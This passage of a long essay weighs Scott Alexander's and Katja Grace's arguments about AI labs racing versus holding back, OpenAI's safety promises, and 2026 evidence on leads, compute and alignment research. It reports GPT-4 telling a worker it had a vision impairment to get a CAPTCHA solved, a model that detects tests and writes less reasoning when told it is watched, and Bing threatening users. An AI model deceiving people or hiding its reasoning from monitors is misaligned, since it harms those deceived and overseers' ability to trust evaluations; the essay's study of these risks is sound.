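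She also thinks they pictured the wrong measures, usually terrorism or a miraculous world government, when she means ordinary ones that don't require a worldwide agreement. Researchers can decline to work on dangerous systems, or agree in advance on the conditions under which they would stop. Funders can move money to safer projects, and labs can publish less of what helps their rivals. Governments can restrict the supply of chips.

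#### Restraint in other technologies

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution or for ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, paused their own work and then accepted limits on it. She also names nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning.

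Her best example is the genetic modification of humans. It could make a country more competitive, and no treaty forced countries to avoid it, yet hardly anyone pursues it. China imprisoned a man who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, which counts against the claim that China will always build what America gives up.

The vaccine ban shows that regulators can stop a useful technology for decades, though it is hardly evidence that they should. Many of the other technologies also offered their developers far less money and power than AGI seems to. Grace answers that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

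Grace thinks restraint might not need much enforcement. Nobody has to stop people from eating sand, because almost nobody wants to. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, they have as little reason to build it, and good information might be enough to stop them. Alexander's history counts against this. The labs' founders knew the arguments and started AI companies anyway, presumably because each thought the danger was lower in their own hands. More information about the danger in general wouldn't change that belief.

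#### When a race rewards holding back

Alexander's choice between dates assumes that somebody will build superintelligence, so the careful may as well do it first. Grace tests this with three simple games between two players, each of whom can build or hold back. Building costs 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so both players lose 10. In the last game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the arms race rules apply. One player's average payoffs are:

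| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player builds alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| The rival builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, it is always better to build. Building yields 9 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 rather than −10 if the rival builds. Both players therefore build and end up worse off than if neither had. In the suicide race, it is always better to hold back. With a 50% chance of doom, the best move is to copy the rival. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 0 and building yields −1. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10.

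The same calculation works for any chance of doom *p*. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it beats holding back only when *p* is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better when *p* is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player should do whatever the other does.

Few people at the labs would put the risk as high as 45%, and below that Grace's game is an ordinary arms race. But she chose the numbers only for illustration, and she counted extinction as no worse than losing to a rival, with a loss of 10 for each. If extinction is a loss of 100, building first is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 8%. The 90% limit doesn't change, because a rival who builds exposes both players to extinction anyway. With the larger loss, someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20% should hold back if the rival will,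 and build if the rival won't. Each side then mainly needs to know what the other will do, and Grace recommends talking to the supposed opponent.

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, according to the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

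In a true prisoner's dilemma, which is what Grace means by an arms race, a lab would keep building even if it knew that all the others had stopped. People who ask for a way to slow down together, if they mean it, are describing a different game, in which each player copies the other. Signing the letter was easy and did not commit any lab to slow down. The letter still supports Alexander's view that labs can't easily stop alone, and Grace's view that many of them might stop together.

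Grace also built a more complicated spreadsheet model, in which two players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one low-danger case, an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and would handle even an aligned AGI slightly worse, wasting it 5% of the time. A player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race, but half of that player's safety work carries over to the rival. In Grace's model, the player should still put everything into safety, even though these conditions seem to favor racing.

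A rough calculation favors safety work over racing. A good future counts as 1, and doom or a mediocre future counts as 0. If both players race, the winner's AI is unaligned and the result is worth 0.86, whoever wins. If one player does only safety work, the rival wins with half of the safety it needs. Assuming that gives an even chance of an aligned AI, which is worth 0.95 in the rival's hands, the expected value is the average of 0.95 and 0.86, or about 0.9.

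All of that gain comes from safety work the rival adopts. If the rival ignored it, giving up the race would also be worth 0.86, and the player would do better by mixing safety and speed. This is close to the real disagreement with Alexander, who expected OpenAI to use alignment research and Facebook to ignore it. It also supports his alliance, because labs on good terms with safety researchers are more likely to use their work.

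#### Whether asking for caution is a betrayal

Grace objects to the language of cooperation and betrayal. She argues that many AI researchers also think AI is dangerous, so people who ask for caution are often taking the researchers' side. In the survey she cites, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. She also denies that researchers have a moral right to endanger the world. If safety advocates keep quiet while the labs build, she doesn't see what the labs are contributing to the "cooperation". Advocates may well fear that the labs will punish them for speaking up, but she thinks they should say so rather than call their silence cooperation.

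Alexander was asking what the AI safety community should do, but people outside it could act too. Many of them also don't want to die, and they have no friendships at DeepMind to protect.

She is less sure about the labs' arguments for moving quickly, which she thinks could go either way. She particularly doubts the value of having caring people at the companies. If a superhuman AI would pursue bad goals no matter who switched it on, their good intentions won't help much if they still switch it on. But she says she would "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

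### A shared hope for technological utopia

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a blog post that borrows Alexander's heading, gives another reason why safety researchers and AI builders go to the same parties. Unlike oil companies and environmentalists, the two groups share a goal. Both think humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for getting there. They disagree mostly about how hard AGI will be to align.

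The post divides environmentalists into three kinds. Some want less economic activity, some want abundant energy from other sources, and some want to make fossil fuels cleaner, for instance by building pipelines that are less likely to spill. AI safety researchers resemble the people who work on safer pipelines, and nobody would be surprised if one of those people later founded a fracking company. AI Impacts would like to see more people take the equivalent of the renewable energy approach and try to cure diseases or extend human life directly, without assuming that AGI has to come first.

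This fits Alexander quite well. In October 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI there was more than a 50% chance of death or steep decline within a century. Someone with those beliefs might want a short pause but would not want to shut the labs for good. Grace had noticed a more personal version of the same hope, since a delay of some decades would do posterity very little harm, but people alive now might die just before the utopia arrives.

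If the shared hope holds the two groups together, some of Alexander's strategic reasons may be justifications people found afterwards. The reasons could still be correct. But advocates might then keep working with the labs even after a company stopped being careful, or after it became clear that hostility would not help Facebook.

A commenter on *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, thought the comparison with oil overstated the harm restraint would do. Billions of people would now die without abundant energy, but a society that had seen the danger at the start of the industrial revolution could have moved away from fossil fuels with much less harm. The commenter thought AI was still closer to that early stage, and that people could give it up altogether without much suffering. Giving it up gets harder every year as more people and companies come to rely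 on it.

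## The case that OpenAI was making the danger worse

In August 2022, Alexander counted OpenAI among the labs that safety advocates should hesitate to attack. Seven months later, in a reply to Altman's statement, he compared the company to an oil giant. He complained that it was using up the time researchers needed to make AI safe and wondered whether its talk of safety was a sham, but he also thanked the company.

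### The ExxonMobil comparison

Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten opens with an imaginary ExxonMobil statement on climate change. In it, the company says that preventing climate change is its core value and that it has listened to the world's top environmental activists. It promises to do everything they want "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat", and it adds firm commitments.

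Alexander thinks an environmentalist would be pleased at first, but would then wonder whether climate change becomes a threat at a single, easily noticed point, and whether that point is still ahead. The company expresses no regret about decades of selling oil and plans to keep selling it until then. Even if its executives are honest, they have a motive to keep waiting for final proof of a crisis, because they can keep pumping oil until they have it.

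He felt the same way about OpenAI, which didn't apologise for "doing normal AI company stuff in the past" or plan to stop. The criticism is slightly unfair, since OpenAI wrote that it was already "becoming increasingly cautious" about creating and releasing models. But it gave no example of anything it had delayed or given up.

Alexander also explains where the comparison fails. Every extra half-degree of warming does some harm, while AI may be harmless until it reaches a certain level. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, hadn't hurt anyone, and he expected that GPT-4 probably wouldn't either. A company could therefore have good reasons to move fast now and become careful later, and he wrote out the race, compute and fire alarm arguments to see what those reasons might be. He finds a promise to become careful later more believable from OpenAI than from an oil company. Another difference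 in OpenAI's favour is that selling oil doesn't help anyone build solar panels, while OpenAI says that alignment researchers learn from its models.

Real oil companies give some reason for suspicion. In the EA Forum discussion *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, the former climate activist wrote that they could personally confirm the hypothetical. Another commenter cited BP, whose chief executive, Bernard Looney, had just defended a retreat from its climate plans. Looney said that three or four years earlier people had talked mainly about cleaner energy, and now they talked much more about whether energy was secure and affordable. The commenter concluded that if expected profits rise, an oil company can't be trusted to keep its promises for even a few years, even when it has spent money on them. OpenAI's promise raises a similar concern, because the company says it will be most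 careful close to AGI, when its models will probably be worth the most.

### Burning timeline

The burning timeline argument is that a harmless model can still do damage if it leads to a dangerous one sooner. This applies even if chatbots are fun and harmless, which OpenAI's defenders could give as a reason to build them now and worry later.

Alexander illustrates this argument with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. In 2022 its forecasters expected human-like AI in 2040 and superintelligence around 2043, which left alignment researchers twenty years to work out how to control it. He says OpenAI's spending and research then sped up the whole field. By March 2023 the forecast for superintelligence was 2031, which left researchers eight years. Alexander changes the oil story to match, so that environmentalists expect to have solar power ready in 2045, but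 ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that will put all major cities underwater by 2031.

He adds in brackets that the new date "seems kind of like an over-update", meaning the forecasters had probably changed their estimate too much, but he doesn't offer his own date. If the right date was 2037, for example, researchers had fourteen years left and had lost six years rather than twelve.

A more serious problem with the figures is that forecasters can bring a date forward either because somebody has sped AI up or because they have learned that it was always going to be easier than they thought. One of Alexander's readers explained this with a diamond mine that has a portal to hell somewhere beneath it. A miner digs ten feet and breaks into a cavern a thousand feet deep. Everybody panics, and forecasters raise their odds of a demon invasion, but the miner removed only ten feet of rock, and the cavern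 was already there. On this view, ChatGPT mostly revealed how close dangerous AI was, and Metaculus forecasts would have moved even if OpenAI had never explained how ChatGPT worked.

This is a good objection to blaming OpenAI for all twelve years, but it doesn't clear the company, because news of a cavern full of diamonds attracts more miners. The former activist wrote that ChatGPT had drawn billions into AI from people who would never have looked at it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the statement, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, thought ChatGPT had "massively" accelerated the race. Altman had suggested that short timelines make coordination easier, and the commenter replied that releasing ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination worse.

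OpenAI accepted that this could happen. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published later in March 2023, used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that OpenAI's products would start a race, lower safety standards, spread bad norms and hasten the arrival of advanced AI. The company expected GPT-4 to affect other countries mainly by increasing demand there for competing products.

How much time OpenAI actually burned is very uncertain. Some of the most specific guesses come from a debate over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT. Some people thought the research had done more harm than good. Christiano (2023) defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, about five weeks before Alexander's post.

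In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant granted that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. The participant guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, but acknowledged that ChatGPT had also sped things up in other ways. The other side suggested that ChatGPT and similar products might have to account for $50 billion to $125 billion, a quarter of the total. If the effect grows in proportion, that would bring AGI forward by about three months.

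These guesses cover only the money that followed one kind of product. Alexander is complaining about everything OpenAI had done since 2015, including showing that simply making language models larger works so well. One of his readers doubted that all of it had sped AI up by more than a year. Nobody can check any of these numbers, but the twelve-year change on Metaculus is a poor measure of what OpenAI caused. The true figure could be much smaller and still matter. In 2026 Amodei thought an extra year or two, at the right moment, could greatly reduce the risk.

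People often defend OpenAI by saying that somebody else would have built ChatGPT anyway. That would excuse the company only if Google or another rival would have released something similar at about the same time. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have made it or something equally good without RLHF, because Schulman had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. This is a decent defence of Christiano but not of OpenAI, since Schulman co-founded the company and GPT-3 was its model.

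### Gradual deployment at full speed

OpenAI believed that gradual deployment would make up for some of the lost time. Alexander doesn't dispute this, but under his version of the policy, the company would not have released a new model until society had fully adapted to the last one and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February. Alexander expected OpenAI to announce GPT-4 "in a few months", and it did so within weeks. That made three releases in less than four months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to the first two, or that alignment researchers had done more than begin to study them.

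One reader objected that society has never fully adapted to sugar, cars or social media either. Taken literally, Alexander's rule would probably forbid a second model forever. But he could ask for much less, such as that outside researchers finish their safety tests of a model before its public release. OpenAI didn't meet that standard with GPT-4.

OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, which tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In one test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker it contacted asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tried were ineffective at copying themselves. However, ARC couldn't train the model further for the task, and it had no access to the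 final version, which was more capable in some of the relevant ways. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on the day of the launch, ARC would have to do this further training and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the launched model.

The same report contains the best evidence that OpenAI did sometimes hold back. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before releasing GPT-4, partly because it was worried about acceleration. It also recruited forecasters with good track records and asked how changes to the launch would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched anyway. It called its forecasting method experimental and didn't publish the size of the predicted effect, which may have been too small to justify the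 delay.

### Lying, marketing or a bad plan

Alexander then considers the possibility that OpenAI is "a normal corporation" that wants to make money and publishes nice statements to ward off criticism. Parts of Altman's statement fit this reading. OpenAI wrote that more use of AI would generally do good and that it wanted to promote that use, as a company selling AI would. The compute argument is open to the same suspicion, because Altman later tried to raise money to make more AI chips, which is odd if he feared a large stock of unused hardware.

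Alexander quotes an even more cynical theory from the writer Brian Chau. If OpenAI calls itself exciting and innovative, people will dismiss this as advertising, but if it warns that its products might become superintelligent and take over the world, it seems to be criticising itself, so people conclude that the products must be extraordinary.

Alexander wasn't sure that this was too cynical. He pointed out, against the cynical view, that OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding in 2015, when an article announced that Musk had started a company to make sure AI didn't destroy the world. OpenAI had no chatbot to advertise then, although it did need donors and staff. But he couldn't explain why people with those fears had done so much to start a race. If they were the kind of people who would do that, almost any level of cynicism would be justified. "I hate this conclusion," he wrote.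 By November 2026 he was arguing publicly against the idea that the labs' warnings are a sales pitch.

Alexander drew a rule of thumb from FTX that falls between trust and cynicism. Nobody knew about the fraud, he writes, but everybody knew FTX's reputation for sketchy, cutthroat behaviour. Bankman-Fried also published many well-written statements about the good he would do, and Alexander thinks many people at FTX sincerely believed in it. So when friends who are better at reading people get a bad feeling about a company like that, he wants to remember that its leaders may be lying, or that they may be less clever than they think and lose control of their plan before they get to the part where they do good.

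The second possibility doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to be dishonest. It also fits the race argument worryingly well, because under that argument the lab does the dangerous work before the careful work.

A reader of the post had once worked at a hospital that used sharp practices to increase its income and protect staff who had harmed patients. Nearly all of the reader's colleagues were conscientious and genuinely kind, but they showed that kindness mainly to each other. The reader advised Alexander to ignore how nice AI executives were to him and look at what their organisations did.

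### Why he still thanked OpenAI

After all this, Alexander writes that safety advocates will realistically thank OpenAI profusely and "cross our fingers really hard that they're telling the truth". One reader was baffled, because nearly everything in the essay had suggested that OpenAI was chasing profit.

The ending makes more sense as advice to people with very little power. They couldn't stop GPT-4, but OpenAI had volunteered what looked like commitments. Public opinion might enforce some of them, and courts perhaps others. Alexander wanted advocates to thank OpenAI, help it make the promises firmer, and then hold it to them. They didn't have to like the company or "stop preparing for them to betray us".

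Alexander uses OpenAI's promise to assist rivals as an example of how its commitments could be firmer. The charter says OpenAI would typically start helping a rival that had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander asks who decides whether the chance is better than even, what counts as AGI, and which rivals are safety-conscious enough to qualify. He wants OpenAI to settle in advance what would trigger its promises and what it would then do, so that nobody can change the terms later. He set himself a reminder for 1 March 2024 to check whether anything had come of it. In the oil analogy, the equivalent would be ExxonMobil legally binding itself to change its ways when warming passes 1.5°C. That promise would be easier to write, because scientists can measure warming, but there is no agreed measure of how close a lab is to AGI.

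Alexander also offered a hopeful explanation for why OpenAI had published the statement, though he called it "total guesswork". Perhaps Microsoft had asked for a cool AI, OpenAI had handed over a rough draft of GPT-4, and Microsoft had skipped important steps and released it as the Bing chatbot. In this account, OpenAI was embarrassed when Bing began threatening users, some alignment experts took the chance to propose safety testing, and OpenAI agreed for both selfish and altruistic reasons. If this was even slightly true, Alexander found it really encouraging, because other labs might follow OpenAI. It would also have been a small success for the fire alarm argument, because a harmless scare would have made a lab more careful.

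### Soares's comments on the draft

Nate Soares commented on Altman's draft before OpenAI published it. He later made his comments public, along with blunter versions, because he thought Altman had adjusted the wording without engaging with their main disagreements. He had wanted a longer exchange and suspected he had been too polite to get one.

Soares praised several things in the draft, including the assist clause and the willingness to treat the risks as existential. He also agreed that society shouldn't give up AGI forever. But while Alexander thinks gradual deployment is a sensible policy that OpenAI isn't following, Soares thinks it wouldn't work even if OpenAI followed it. He expects sudden changes that releasing a series of weak systems won't smooth out, and he thinks people will still have to get a dangerous system right on the first try. He added that the plan looked like a rationalisation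 for continuing to do "fun/cool work" on more capable AI.

Alexander and Soares therefore differ on the remedy. A two-year wait between ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have answered much of Alexander's complaint. Soares would have welcomed the delay only for the alignment research people could do in the meantime. He thought that if work on capabilities stopped at once, researchers would have many years of catching up to do, for example on understanding what happens inside the models. If capabilities kept their lead, or even if the lead shrank slightly, he wrote, "we die".

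He also rejected Altman's hope of sharing access to AGI widely. He expected the first AGIs to be powerful enough to overwhelm the rest of the world, so giving everyone equal access sounded to him like putting "a nuclear bomb in every household". He could accept wide access after the most dangerous period had passed. Until then, he would support a lab that made its AGI research secret because it didn't trust the world to use the results wisely, a step Alexander never asks OpenAI to take.

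Altman did change some of the draft. He had written that gradual deployment would "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right, and he changed "avoid" to "minimize". He added the sentence about raising the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. He also deleted a sentence about OpenAI's approach to alignment research, an approach Soares had said basically wouldn't work unless the early systems were already very well aligned. But when Soares complained that the promise to change plans if deployment became too harmful was too vague, Altman only specified that he meant plans "around continuous deployment", which narrowed the promise without adding a test for when it would apply.

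Soares judged that OpenAI was "on track to get everyone killed", regardless of its statement. His judgment depends heavily on the premise that the change from weak to dangerous AI will be abrupt. If the change is gradual, people can learn from each model in time to apply the lessons to the next, and Altman's approach looks much better. Alexander's criticism doesn't require an abrupt change, since a company can leave too little time between models even if progress is smooth.

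### Replies in OpenAI's defence

Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI as a visiting scientist working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety (Filan, 2023), replied a few days after Alexander's post. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he recalled that rationalist friends had asked how he could defend the company's existence. They said it had joined with Microsoft to bait Google into a race that would use up the little time left for alignment.

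Aaronson told his friends that his job was to make OpenAI's products safer, partly by watermarking AI-written text so that people could identify it, and asked whether they would prefer that he stopped. They said no, they loved that he was there, and only wondered why he didn't seem more sad about it. This shows that OpenAI employed people to do useful safety work and even its critics wanted them to stay. It doesn't answer the friends' charge, because a company can hire good safety researchers and still leave them less time to work.

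Aaronson comes closer to an answer when he estimates the danger. He put the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he wanted research to go ahead "with extreme caution". But the critics argue that hurrying changes both probabilities, making the bad outcome more likely and the good one less likely. OpenAI also can't rely too much on his optimism after promising to act as if the risks were existential. Aaronson fully endorsed Altman's statement, linked to Alexander's reply, and hoped, as Alexander did, that society would hold OpenAI to what Altman had written.

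Two weeks earlier, in *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson (2023) had offered a climate analogy that points the other way from the ExxonMobil one. He blamed the activists who opposed nuclear power for helping to cause the climate crisis. They were certain that they were saving the future from a frightening technology, but they left the world burning fossil fuels. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks caution can do no harm. But the analogy works less well for a delay of a few years, which was all Alexander was asking for, than for a technology that people abandoned for decades. Aaronson also acknowledged that safety wasn't his main reason for wanting models like GPT to exist, and wrote that a central part of it was "curiosity and wonder".

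Several of Alexander's readers defended the early releases. They argued that if OpenAI had gone quiet after GPT-2 and tested ChatGPT only in private, the public would have learned much later how far AI had come, and outside researchers would have had nothing to study. This is probably the best reason for having released ChatGPT, but it is a weaker reason for following it so quickly with Bing and GPT-4, since the public had already noticed AI's progress by February.

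Another argument is that the kind of AI matters as much as when it arrives. In a footnote to *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman calls it a gift that progress came from language models, which can learn from what people write and prefer. He had once feared that AGI would come from agents that competed with each other and evolved intelligence in ways nobody could observe. If language models are easier to align, speeding them up could make the world safer by keeping a worse kind of AI from reaching AGI first, even if it shortens timelines. Alexander doesn't discuss this in the post. By 2026, though, OpenAI was less sure of the advantage. Pachocki conceded that reading a model's reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to monitor it.

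## Whether a lead can be won, kept and spent on safety

In the March 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander made the race, compute and fire alarm arguments depend on three conditions:

1. Burning timeline now really buys extra time later. Racing for a lead makes sense, for example, only if a lab can get the lead and keep it.
2. A little time later is worth a lot of time now.
3. Everyone plays their part until the end. Companies that race today become careful when the stakes rise, and governments respond sensibly to a crisis.

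He doubted all three. Since then he has come round to part of the second, and there is much more evidence on the others.

### How long leads last

Alexander argued in 2023 that nobody had managed to stay ahead. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had then matched OpenAI's language models within months, and little-known start-ups had matched its image generator, DALL-E, just as quickly. He concluded that the research had only "moved everyone forward together and burned timelines for no reason".

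Within weeks OpenAI released GPT-4. It had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests, for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. By the summer of 2026 the top spot had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model stayed there for about seven weeks.

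So Alexander was wrong about the following year and right about the two after it. GPT-4 is also a problem for the race argument. OpenAI had a lead of about a year in 2023, but by that argument it was too early to use it. OpenAI lost the lead long before models became dangerous enough to make a pause worthwhile.

The count of 17 somewhat overstates how often the lead passed between companies, because it includes times when a company replaced its own top model. According to Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI had the top model from December 2025 until at least mid-June 2026, with four models in a row. But in June its best model led Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 by only 0.3 points, 161.3 to 161.0. That is about a week of progress at the rate the top score had been rising, and Epoch's uncertainty range for each model is around ten points wide.

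Results later in the year were similar. In September the company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first among labs on its own index, OpenAI second and Meta third. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Google announced a model in October that topped a new version of this index, though nobody outside Google could use it yet. By November OpenAI's latest model had matched Anthropic's on Epoch's index and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

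Insiders don't always agree with the indexes either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports a near-consensus among insiders in early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead where it mattered, while Epoch's scores put OpenAI first. The newsletter called the contest "too close to call". To spend exactly its lead on safety, a lab has to know how long the lead is, and at the moment it may not know whether it is ahead.

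None of this would matter much if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down together. The lead that counts in the race argument is the one over developers who would carry on regardless. Alexander doesn't measure it, but Epoch's scores allow a rough estimate using open-weight models, which anyone can download and which mostly come from Chinese companies:

- Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score seven months earlier.
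- DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 eight and a half months earlier.
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4 the same week, five months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score.

The careful labs therefore have a joint lead of five to nine months, give or take a few because the scores are uncertain. This is much less than the two years in Alexander's example, though he seems to have adjusted to a shorter lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For October 2026* (2026) discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which supposes a six-month American lead over China and a pause of up to 5.99 months.

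The race argument also assumes that the leader's speed doesn't affect when rivals arrive. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. If so, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals, which makes a lead harder to build. Slowing down would leave rivals less to copy, so the leader might be able to pause for somewhat longer than its lead.

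The best test of the first condition would be for the leading labs to hold back for several months and see whether they were still ahead. This has happened once on a very small scale, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra around the end of September. Less than two months later, its next Astra model was level with Anthropic's best on Epoch's index. This suggests that a lab can delay for some weeks without falling behind, but it is little evidence about a delay of six months.

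### What a late year has to be worth

Alexander didn't put a number on the second condition, but one can be worked out from the figures in his post. Metaculus's date for superintelligence moved from 2043 to 2031, and the careful lab in his race argument has a two-year lead. If racing caused the whole change, alignment researchers lost twelve early years and gained two late ones, so a late year would have to be worth six early ones for them to break even.

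The twelve years are probably too many, and a two-year lead now looks too generous as well. The price depends heavily on both guesses:

| Early years lost | Late time gained | Early years that one late year must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 years | 6 |
| 6 | 2 years | 3 |
| 12 | 6 months | 24 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4 |
| 1 | 6 months | 2 |

A year with nearly dangerous models is plausibly worth two years with weak ones, but it is hard to believe that it is worth twenty-four.

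This sum overstates the case for racing, because faster progress shortens every stage, including the last one. Suppose researchers learn most from the models that appear in the final fifth of the wait. If the wait is twenty years, that stage lasts four years. If it is eight years, the stage lasts 1.6 years, and a two-year pause extends it to 3.6. The careful lab has then given up 9.6 early years and 0.4 late ones. With these figures, racing gains late time only if the final stage takes up less than a sixth of the wait. Alexander doesn't make this objection. Someone who accepts the compute argument could reply that hurrying now makes the final stage longer.

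#### Whether late time is better

The alignment researchers Alexander spoke to in 2023 said they already had as much work as they could handle. They could probably have done better research with more advanced models, but would have preferred to understand the existing ones before the next generation arrived. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

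Amodei, by contrast, writes in his September 2026 essay that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense", because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This argument suits his interests, since his company would have had to slow down in 2023. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position that year, which justified building large models partly by the safety research they allowed. But he is probably right that researchers can study more of the behaviour that worries them now than they could then.

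Alexander came to a similar view before Amodei's essay. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, from July 2026, he recalled the 2023 argument for saving a pause until near the end, when even six months would give a lot of breathing room. He thought the argument had "aged well" and that the moment it described was "right now". He added that AI will be even better in a year, but that this is always a reason to wait another year, and at some point it will be too late.

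A pause may well be worth more in 2026 than it was in 2023, but that doesn't mean the labs were right to race in the meantime. Alexander endorsed the timing of the pause but didn't say that it justified the racing.

#### Whether AI speeds up alignment research

Extra time late in the race would be worth most if AI did much of the alignment work itself. AI can do difficult research in some fields. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, Claude and a human mathematician proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November and wrote the proof in a language a computer can check. Alignment researchers have no such checker. If an AI proposes a way to make its successor safe, people have to judge whether it works, and they may not discover a mistake in time.

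There is little direct evidence, and it is not very encouraging. Zvi's *AI #194* reported in November that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, underperforms on safety research tasks. The same issue covers a report on how much AI is accelerating AI research, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. After reading the METR report, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. If AI helps capability researchers more than safety researchers, every month of ordinary progress leaves safety researchers further behind, even as their work speeds up. A pause would help, because safety researchers could keep using the best existing models while nobody built better ones.

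Stronger models can also be harder to study. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that, around half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. If a model can detect a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The models that researchers most need to understand may therefore give them less reliable data than the weaker models of 2023 did.

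In October, interpretability researchers claimed that individual neurons in AI models mostly have a single meaning and that people could label them one by one. Zvi, in *AI #191*, thought the first reactions went too far but still called it excellent news that made the problem look substantially easier. It is unclear how much of this progress depended on having stronger models.

Someone could test the second condition by giving similar teams of researchers the same alignment problems and models from different years, then comparing how far each team got. The labs could do this with their own old models. The experiment would leave out the hardest problems, because nobody knows how to grade solutions to them, but it would be better than comparing Amodei's memory of 2023 with that of Alexander's sources.

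### Whether compute still sets the pace

The compute argument works only if compute grows, as Alexander put it, "slowly and conspicuously".

The expectation that computing capacity would grow slowly was wrong. According to Second Thoughts, the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022, doubling about every five months. The chip industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to designs for AI. In 2023 Alexander thought a lab would need a while to raise even $1 billion, but by 2026 a leading model cost several billion.

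A purchase of that size is hard to hide, although ChinaTalk mentions smuggling as one way Chinese labs get American chips. Only five companies have been able to spend that much, and according to Second Thoughts, three of them have little to show for it.

The argument also requires people to find most of the easy algorithmic improvements before an AI can. The training compute estimates that Epoch AI lists next to its scores suggest that they haven't. DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute. GPT-5 scored higher than xAI's Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier and used perhaps eight times as much. Epoch labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and DeepSeek may have saved some effort by learning from American models. Even so, if a company can still cut compute that much within nine months, an AI that looked for savings would presumably find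 plenty too. This inference goes beyond what Alexander wrote about compute, but it counts against the argument he built for OpenAI.

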